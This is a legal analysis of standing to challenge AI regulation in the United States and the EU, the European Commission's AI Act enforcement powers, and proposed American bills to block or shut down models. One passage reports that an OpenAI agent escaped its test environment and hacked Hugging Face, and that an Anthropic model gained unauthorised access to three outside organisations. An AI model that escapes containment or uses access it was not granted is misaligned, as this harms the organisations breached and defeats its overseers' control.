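The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone, an abortion drug, in 2000. It relaxed its restrictions in 2016, for instance by requiring one visit to a clinic instead of three, and in 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that visit. Several doctors and four medical associations that opposed abortion sued in 2022. According to Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a judge in Texas in effect ordered the drug off the market, the Supreme Court suspended the order, and in June 2024 all nine justices held that none of the claimants had standing.

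The claimants neither prescribed nor took the drug, and the FDA did not require them to do anything. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a claimant must be able to answer "What's it to you?" The doctors said they might have to complete abortions in an emergency, against their consciences. That would have been a real injury, but federal law lets doctors refuse, and the claimants could not name anyone who had been forced to take part since 2000.

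The doctors also said that patients with complications would take up their time and raise their insurance costs. Kavanaugh found this speculative and too remote. He reasoned that their theory would let an emergency doctor sue whenever an agency raised a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour. He also held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", so the associations could not rely on the money they had spent on studies and petitions against the drug.

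Georgia's lawyers cited the ruling on the day it came out, against voters and a campaign group who were challenging the state's electronic voting system (Russo, Tyson and colleagues, 2024, *State Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority*). The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing in 2025.

Suppose Congress created an agency to license AI models, and the agency approved one that a resident feared would help criminals attack the power grid. She would be harmed only if a criminal chose this model over others, the model made the attack possible, and the attack cut off her electricity. Each step depends on someone outside the case. Her position is better than the doctors' in one way, because a dangerous model can physically harm people who never use it, which a pill generally does not. But without evidence that an attack was likely, a court would almost certainly dismiss her case.

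A rival developer would find it easier to challenge the same approval. Kavanaugh noted that the doctors did not sell a competing drug, and he listed competitors among those whom lax regulation may injure. The company best placed to sue over a dangerous model might therefore mainly want to keep a competing product off the market.

Even with standing, the resident would be unlikely to win. Direct challenges to drug approvals are rare and "almost never succeed", according to Sharkey and Kenny, because courts defer strongly to the FDA's scientific judgment. Judges would probably defer to an AI agency's safety tests in the same way.

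### Refusals to enforce the law

Prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the FDA refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has limited staff and must choose its cases, as a prosecutor does, and that an agency is not using its power against anyone when it does nothing.

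A claimant can overcome this presumption if the statute tells the agency when it must act. In *Cook v. FDA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could not let states import an unapproved execution drug, because the statute required the agency to refuse such shipments. *Heckler* also left open whether courts could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's duties.

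A lawsuit over the sale of TikTok's assets is now testing these exceptions. The TikTok law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days. President Trump granted five and told the attorney general not to enforce the law, although it required the Justice Department to investigate violations. The department took no public step to do so, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026). In January 2026, Trump approved a sale of TikTok's American business.

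Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, sued in the D.C. Circuit in March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026) describes their claim that the sale left ByteDance in effective control and lowered the value of their investments. They want the court to order the investigations. A former ByteDance employee joined them, alleging that he lost his job because of the deal and that it reduced the value of his stock. The government answered that they sued too late, that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses and that it had not dismissed the employee. In July the court left these objections to the panel that will hear the whole case.

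The duty to investigate gives the engineers a good answer to *Heckler*, but their claims of injury are weak. The government can also cite *United States v. Texas* (2023), in which two states complained that federal officials were arresting too few immigrants. The Supreme Court held, 8–1, that the states had no standing, because one party generally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes another. It suggested that the result might differ if officials wholly abandoned their duties. A future AI law could raise the same problem if an administration declined to apply it.

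### Refusals to make rules

A citizen can also ask an agency for a new rule, and courts are more willing to review a refusal to make one than a decision not to pursue a violation. In 1999, campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, and it refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four because it had relied on reasons that the Clean Air Act did not allow, such as the president's foreign policy. The majority explained that agencies refuse requests for rules far less often than they decline to pursue violations, that these refusals depend more on law, and that agencies must explain them publicly. Review of such refusals is still "extremely limited".

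Massachusetts had standing because the rising sea was submerging coastal land it owned. The majority also gave states "special solicitude" in deciding whether they can sue. American cars produced only a small share of the world's emissions, but the majority found it sufficient that regulating them would have slowed the damage somewhat.

A state whose public hospitals had suffered AI-assisted attacks might use the same argument to demand a rule on testing AI models. The state would need a statute that gave an agency both the power to make the rule and a standard for deciding whether to make it. No general federal AI statute did so in early December 2026. It is also unclear how much special solicitude states still receive after *United States v. Texas*.

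### Small risks and large memberships

Many safety complaints concern a tiny risk to each person. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the NRDC, an environmental group with nearly half a million members, established standing based on such a risk. The EPA had allowed 16.8 million pounds of new production and use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

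The court first dismissed the case, calling the health risks "too speculative and hypothetical", in the words of Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). It had looked at the risk per year. On rehearing, the EPA's own expert explained that lifetime risk was a better measure. The EPA put a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 129,000, and the pesticide industry put it at about 1 in 200,000. For 500,000 members, the expected numbers of cancers are:

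- EPA estimate: 500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9
- industry estimate: 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5

The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's members would develop cancer and held that this was enough for NRDC to sue, without deciding whether counting expected cancer cases was the right approach. NRDC then lost on the merits because it relied on agreements between governments that American courts could not enforce.

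A year later the same court became much stricter. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that a rule on tyre-pressure warnings was too weak and would leave several hundred Americans a year with avoidable injuries. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, held that a claimant must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is counted. The group could not meet this test by adding together 130,000 remote claims. The court asked for more evidence and dismissed the case in 2008.

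The risk figures make the two results hard to reconcile. If "several hundred" means 300, each of the country's 300 million people faced a risk of one in a million per year. Over ten years the risk is 1 in 100,000, higher than either estimate in the pesticide case. It is also uncertain how much of the pesticide ruling survives *Summers*, in which the Supreme Court later required an identified injured member. In the paper *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Mank (2011) somewhat revised the view he had taken of this a year earlier.

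### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are far above 1 in 129,000. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260.

But those estimates cover all AI, and a claimant must show how much risk the challenged decision adds. Suppose approving one model accounts for a thousandth of the total. The superforecasters' estimate then gives an added risk of about 1 in 260,000, lower than either figure in the pesticide case, and the experts' estimate gives about 1 in 33,000, higher than both. The result would depend on which forecasters the judge believed and on the model's share of the total risk, which nobody knows how to measure. In the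 pesticide case, both sides used the same scientific model, and their answers differed by less than a factor of two.

A large membership does not help a group sue over this risk either. People develop skin cancer separately, so even on the industry's estimate, there was more than a 90% chance that at least one member of a group of 500,000 would get it. Extinction would kill every member or none, so the chance that it harms at least one member is the same for a group of five as for a group of 500,000.

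A claimant would do better to allege a smaller harm that happens more often. If incident reports showed that criminals had used an earlier model against dozens of hospitals, a hospital association could estimate its members' risk from a more capable successor. That evidence would be much closer to what the court accepted in 2006.

### Whether more people should be able to sue

Under the present rules, companies can nearly always challenge regulation that is too strict, but hardly anyone can challenge regulation that is too weak. An agency that wants to avoid losing in court therefore has a reason to be lenient. In an extreme case, the administration did not enforce the TikTok law, even though the House passed it by 352 votes to 65, the Senate passed it by 79 to 18, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. If the engineers lack standing, the courts may never decide whether that was lawful.

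The Supreme Court has long refused to treat this as a reason to hear a case. In *Alliance*, it repeated that some disputes must be left to the political process, even if nobody can bring them to court. Congress can question officials and cut their budgets. Kavanaugh had argued in the tyre case that almost every government decision slightly changes somebody's risk, so a looser rule would let almost anyone challenge almost anything. Judges would then make safety decisions that voters expect elected officials to make.

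Wider standing could also cause delay. The Texas judge ruled against a drug that had been on the market for more than twenty years, at the request of people who turned out to have no right to sue. A similar order against a widely used model would disrupt many businesses. Opponents of regulation could also use wider standing, for example to get an emergency block order suspended. Judges can limit the damage by refusing temporary relief, but a mistake lasting even a few days could matter if the model were dangerous.

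The case for letting citizens sue is strongest when a statute imposes a clear duty, such as testing a model before approving it or deciding by a fixed date. A judge can enforce that duty without estimating how dangerous the model is. The case is much weaker when the claimant only wants the court to prefer a different estimate of the risk.

### Citizen suits after TransUnion

Congress can create a right to sue by statute. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has let "any person" sue a polluter, or sue the EPA for failing to carry out a mandatory duty. Claimants must generally give 60 days' notice first, which lets the agency fix the problem. An AI statute could do the same, but claimants would still have to show an injury, because the Constitution requires one. The environmentalists in *Lujan* lost because they could not show an injury, even though the Endangered Species Act also lets "any person"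 sue.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this limit to errors made by software. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold lenders an alert for customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Its software compared only first and last names. A dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of a false match, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could recover damages for the alerts. The other 6,332 had a false label in a file that no business had seen. The Court wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact", so the right to sue that Congress had given them was not enough.

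Congress can still let people sue over real harms that the law previously ignored. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters could sue because they lacked information about political spending that they believed a statute required a group to publish. By the same reasoning, a resident might sue over missing safety tests if a law required them to be published. Since *TransUnion*, many courts would also ask what harm the lack of information had caused. A resident who needed the tests to choose a model for a school would have a stronger claim than one who was only curious.

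State courts need not follow the federal rules on standing. A state could let any resident sue a developer in its courts for breaking state AI law, but it could not authorise such a suit against a federal agency.

### England and Strasbourg

English courts ask only whether a claimant has a "sufficient interest" in the matter, under the Senior Courts Act 1981. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged £234 million of British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. None of its members had suffered a particular loss. The judges allowed the case partly because the issue was important and nobody else was likely to bring it. American courts reject that argument. The group won because the aid statute allowed funding only for sound development, and officials had advised that the dam was uneconomic.

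In 2022 the English High Court held that broad stated aims did not entitle the Good Law Project, which brings many cases against the government, to challenge certain public appointments. The Runnymede Trust, a racial equality charity, could challenge them on equality grounds. A British group with expertise in AI safety could therefore probably challenge a regulator's failure to act, though it would still have to show that the failure was unlawful.

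The European Court of Human Rights lets some associations bring cases that their members could not bring alone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposed its members to dangerous heatwaves. Four members also applied as individuals. The Court rejected the individuals' complaints about the climate policy because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough. But it let the association sue and held, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. To bring such a case, an association must be lawfully established, have a relevant purpose, and be qualified to represent the people affected. Under the American *Hunt* test, the association would have needed at least one member who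 could sue alone.

An AI safety group would struggle to extend this ruling to AI. The Strasbourg court designed its test for climate change and relied on broad scientific agreement about the causes and effects of warming. There is no comparable agreement about forecasts of AI catastrophe. The group would also have to go through its national courts first. The EU's AI Act offers a simpler option, since it lets anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected violation without showing that it harmed them.

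## European Commission orders and fines under the AI Act

The European Union has enacted the kind of statute that Congress has only debated. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the AI Act and to make them withdraw a model from the European market. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

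### The Commission's powers

Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. For models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, Article 55 adds duties to test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission has four main ways to enforce these duties:

- It can request documents and information (Article 91).
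- It can evaluate a model, if necessary through outside experts, and demand access to it (Article 92).
- It can request that a provider comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
- It can impose a fine (Article 101).

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

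Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses, so a request to withdraw a model is in effect an order. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A provider would surely argue that withdrawal, the harsher measure, needs at least as much evidence.

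*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It lets the European Commission demand a model's weights and source code, and require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a likely violation.

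That emergency power may be open to challenge, because the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures and the Commission created the power in a regulation that was supposed to settle procedure. But the Commission has a good precedent in *Camera Care* (1980). The EU's Court of Justice held in that case that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the competition regulation did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late.

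The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these powers over models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office new powers over some finished AI products, including most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. OpenAI could therefore face separate cases about a GPT model and ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT case, the AI Office could also impose a penalty of up to 5% of OpenAI's average daily turnover for each day it failed to comply. Article 101 provides no daily penalty for models.

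### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than thirty providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that some concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others concerned copyright and transparency.

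The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had not announced a fine or a withdrawal order.

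Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers the two incidents. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Both companies also disclosed them before 2 August, so a provider facing a fine would argue that the Commission had no power to fine it at the time.

### The right to reply and to see the file

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft rules allowed only 14 days, as Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* noted. The provider also receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not tell the provider what is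 in it. The Commission withholds its internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives a provider facing a withdrawal order the procedural rights in Article 18 of an EU product safety regulation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). The authority must state its exact grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it may act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

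EU courts can annul a measure because of a mistake at this stage. In *Foshan Shunde* (2009), a Chinese maker of ironing boards had too little time to answer the case for import duties. The Court of Justice annulled the duties on its products because the company might have defended itself better with more time. The company did not have to prove that the result would have been different. This is close to the approach in *Hesai* and much more generous to the company than the Washington court's approach to Anthropic's late hearing.

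### An action for annulment

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a provider, European or not, ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a decision addressed to it. The provider must sue within two months of being notified of the decision, with a standard ten-day extension for distance. The Court of Justice hears appeals, but only on points of law.

A provider can challenge only a decision that has binding legal effects, a requirement similar to final agency action in the United States. Preliminary findings do not qualify, so the provider has to wait for the decision itself. The August letters are harder to classify. Each was headed "Simple request for information", and in competition law a company may ignore a simple request and cannot challenge one, whereas a formal decision obliges the company to answer and can be challenged in court. The omnibus makes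 the same distinction for AI products, but Article 91 does not, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. If the letters were binding, a provider that received one on 24 August had to sue by 3 November.

The court can annul a decision because the Commission lacked the power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. It also checks that the Commission had its facts right and that no milder measure would have worked, but on complex scientific questions it looks only for a manifest error.

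*Pfizer Animal Health* (2002) is probably the best guide to how a court would treat an order to withdraw a model. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed for fear that it would make human infections harder to treat, although its own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before a danger is proved, but need a scientific assessment and cannot rely on a purely hypothetical risk. A careful evaluation under Article 92 would probably satisfy that test even if other experts disagreed.

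### Interim relief

Suing does not suspend the decision. The provider has to ask the General Court's president for suspension and show that it has a plausible case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large developer would therefore have to show another kind of harm, such as the permanent loss of customers.

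A court may refuse to suspend an obligation even if it would cause a company irreparable harm. In 2023 Amazon persuaded the president of the General Court to suspend its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish details of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but thought the public interest in the new rules outweighed it. The Commission would have an even stronger argument against suspending an order under the AI Act if it had found that a model could help people carry out cyberattacks.

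A fine causes less difficulty. In competition cases, the Commission usually lets a company that challenges a fine in court provide a bank guarantee or pay provisionally. If the company wins after paying, the Commission must refund the money with interest.

### Changing the amount of a fine

Fines are an exception to the rule that a reviewing court does not remake the decision. Article 101(5) gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction", so they may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that this power covers penalties, while all other Commission decisions under the act receive the usual review.

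The court can decide for itself what fine is appropriate, even if the Commission's figure was lawful, and it can take account of evidence that appeared after the decision. It acts much like a body hearing an appeal on the merits, but only on the amount of the fine. It cannot use this power to redefine the violation, and it generally considers only the arguments the company raises.

In December 2025 the General Court upheld a competition decision against Intel but cut the fine from €376 million to €237 million. In ordinary review it would have had to annul the fine and leave the Commission to set a new one, which might have led to a second lawsuit. A company that sues also risks a higher fine, though increases are very rare. In 2007 the same court raised a fine on the chemical company BASF by about €54,000, even though it had agreed with part of BASF's case.

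### Plaumann and everyone else

Anyone other than the recipient of a decision must normally show "direct and individual concern" to challenge it. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower its import duty. The Court of Justice held that a decision must affect such a claimant because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to them", or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann failed because anyone could start importing clementines.

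If the Commission ordered a provider to withdraw a model, a small company that had built medical software on it might go bankrupt. An American court would very likely give the company standing to challenge the order, but the EU courts in Luxembourg probably would not, because anyone could have built a product on that model. The Commission could also argue that the order changes only the provider's legal position and that the company's losses are an economic side effect. Ordinary users would be denied standing for the same reasons.

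Since the 2009 Lisbon Treaty, challengers no longer have to show individual concern to contest some general rules that need no further implementation. This change does not help the software company, because a withdrawal order is addressed to a single provider.

Campaign groups have even more trouble getting standing to sue. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The Court of Justice held that although climate change may affect each person differently, this does not make each person individually concerned. By this reasoning, the more people a policy endangers, the harder it is for any of them to sue. A group that wanted the Commission to act against a dangerous model would have the same problem.

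The court defends the rule by arguing that outsiders can go to national courts instead and that only the member states can amend the treaty. This defence is fair about the court's role, but it depends on national courts being a workable alternative, which is doubtful for orders the Commission enforces itself.

The software company has two lesser options. It can ask to join the provider's case in support, though its involvement ends if the provider settles. It can also claim damages from the EU without meeting the *Plaumann* test, but it must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect people in its position.

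### Complaints to the Commission

The right to complain to a regulator under Article 85 is of limited use for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about AI systems supervised by the AI Office but excludes violations of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A citizen could use the tool to complain about a chatbot, but not about its developer's failure to assess the risks of the underlying model.

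Under Article 89, only downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems, can file complaints about those duties. They must give reasons, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires them to identify themselves. Having to identify itself may deter a company that depends on the provider it wants to report. Employees of AI companies can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

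A complainant who gets no reply from the Commission can formally call on it to act. If the Commission does not state its position within two months, the complainant has two more months to sue under Article 265 for failure to act. Such a suit seldom achieves much, because a letter of refusal counts as a position and ends the case. The complainant must also show that it was entitled to a decision.

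In competition law, the Commission does not have to investigate every complaint, but it must give reasons for rejecting one, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. The AI Act's rules give complainants weaker rights. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider before closing them. This right gives the provider a good argument for standing to challenge the closure, because EU courts have accepted similar arguments from competition complainants since *Metro* (1977). But the rules don't cover complaints on which the Commission never opens proceedings. The European Ombudsman can investigate such inaction but cannot force the Commission to act.

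### National courts

Under *Foto-Frost* (1987), a national court cannot declare a Commission decision invalid and must refer the question to the Court of Justice if it doubts the decision's validity. The software company would need a real dispute that raises the question. It might sue the provider for cutting off access in breach of contract. The provider would reply that the Commission had ordered it to, and the company could then argue that the order was unlawful. The reference would probably take more than a year, and the national court could not suspend the Commission's order in the meantime. If the provider had missed the two-month deadline to sue under Article 263, it could not take this route itself, because *TWD* (1994) bars anyone who clearly could have sued under that article.

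A consumer organisation may do better by suing the AI provider instead of the Commission. The AI Act is among the laws that approved consumer groups can enforce in national courts under the EU's directive on representative actions. A group could seek an injunction against a provider whose violation of the Act harms consumers. It is uncertain whether the group could rely on the duties in Articles 53 to 55, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce them.

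### A fine and a withdrawal order

Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model that the Commission considers dangerous. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of that turnover, or €600 million. It fines the provider €400 million for failing to assess cyber risks for 16 months and gives it two weeks to withdraw the model.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission sends its preliminary findings and announces that it may order withdrawal |
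| 22 March | Earliest deadline for the provider's reply on the fine |
| 1 June | The Commission notifies the provider of both decisions |
| Early June | The provider sues and asks for suspension of the withdrawal order |
| 15 June | The provider must withdraw the model unless the court has intervened |
| 11 August | Last day to sue, including the ten days for distance |
| Late summer | The General Court's president decides on suspension |
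| 2029 or 2030 | The General Court gives judgment |
| 2031 or later | The Court of Justice decides any appeal |

The provider here has to sue within days, well before the two-month deadline, because the court will not consider suspending a decision until someone has challenged it.

In 2028, new tests show that the model gave attackers no more help than its competitors did. The General Court also finds that the provider neglected its duties for only eight months. The Court could then set the fine itself, at €200 million or lower if it thought the new tests made the violation less serious.

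The court would judge the withdrawal order on the facts as they stood in June 2027. If the Commission's evaluation was sound at that time, the order would stand. If the Commission had ignored an obvious milder measure, such as a filter on cyberattack requests, the court would annul the order, but the Commission could issue a new one with better reasons.

By 2029 the provider would probably have replaced the model anyway. Its best chance of bringing the model back sooner would be to show the Commission the 2028 tests and ask it to lift the order. If the Commission refused to reconsider despite important new facts, the provider could challenge that refusal in a new case.

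## Proposed American powers to block or shut down AI models

The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model, and the developer has to sue afterwards to challenge the order. Congress is considering bills that would give American officials a similar power. Most of the bills would let an official act before a court reviews the order. Under a bill that Anthropic circulated privately, the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model.

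### The proposals

| Proposal | Who decides first | Ground for acting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House since 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government | Dangerous model | Published by Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Announced on 3 December |
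| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | In the House since 23 July |
| Anthropic's bill | A court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked on 16 October |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties for the July FRONTIER Act. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared that version with MONITOR and SAFE AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They considered SAFE AI the strongest, partly because government evaluators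 would test models inside the companies. SAFE AI's emergency power would take effect almost at once, and most of its other measures after 18 months. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and promises developers due process.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency would decide which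 companies, models and incidents the act covers. A developer could probably challenge those rules in court before an emergency arose.

Politico published Anthropic's bill. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Three senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, they had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

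Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act was pressing in August for a committee session on it in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

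### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is an example of a law that would let officials act first. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

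The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk must be close but the disaster itself could come later. Courts have read similar language broadly. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted that a pesticide could be an "imminent hazard" if serious harm was likely during the year or two that a full procedure would take.

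In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws. That argument might only partly succeed under this definition. The bill covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's argument. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use that exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

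The power applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. If a developer trained a dangerous model with fewer operations, the bill would give the secretary no authority to stop it.

### From a provisional order to a final one

The secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger left no time for it. The order would then follow this timetable:

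- **Day 0:** The developer receives the order, which takes effect at once.
- **Day 10:** The developer's right to request a hearing expires.
- **Day 40:** The secretary must have decided on a request made on day 10.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it after making new findings.

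At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the bill does not define. The secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order. The bill makes no exception for classified material, although it lets the secretary send Congress a classified annex. If an order relied on secret test results, the bill would therefore require the secretary to disclose them to the developer.

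The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, conducts the hearing. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency may generally both investigate a case and judge it. But a secretary who has already shut down a well-known model may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

The developer could also ask the secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. The secretary would have to lift it if the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is close to a merits appeal because the developer could submit tests it ran after the order, which a reviewing court would normally ignore. The bill has no clause on judicial review of a refusal to lift an order.

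### What a judge could do

The bill denies courts jurisdiction over a provisional order until it becomes final, except for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A developer that skipped the hearing might reach court sooner, because the secretary could issue a final order soon after day 10. But the secretary could also wait until day 45, and by skipping the hearing the developer would give up its best chance to put its evidence on the record.

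If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a model could be offline for 45 days and a court might never review the order. The bill limits this danger by forbidding a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

A developer might also struggle to challenge an order that it suspected was retaliation for its public criticism. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law and to the secretary's authority, but apparently not to the motive for a particular order. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court required Congress to be very clear if it wants a statute to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. A judge might therefore hear the retaliation claim anyway, but the parties would first have to argue over whether the court could hear it, while the model stayed offline.

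Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for its ruling. It applies arbitrary-and-capricious review and would probably defer to the secretary's prediction of danger. The loser has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

The order remains in force during the case unless the judge decides otherwise. But the judge may suspend a final order "only if the court determines" that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would require even a developer with a strong case to win it before getting any temporary relief.

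### Licences

MONITOR would create a licensing system, under which a stay is much less useful. If a judge suspends a block order, the developer can put the model back online, but suspending a refusal to approve a model does not give the developer approval. The developer still needs the agency to reconsider, or a court order that forces the agency to answer.

The APA requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time, but courts often tolerate delay. Since *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), judges in Washington have asked whether the agency's timing follows a "rule of reason", and agencies have sometimes taken years to decide. A frontier model may be obsolete within months, so a delay that a court considers lawful could have the same effect as a refusal.

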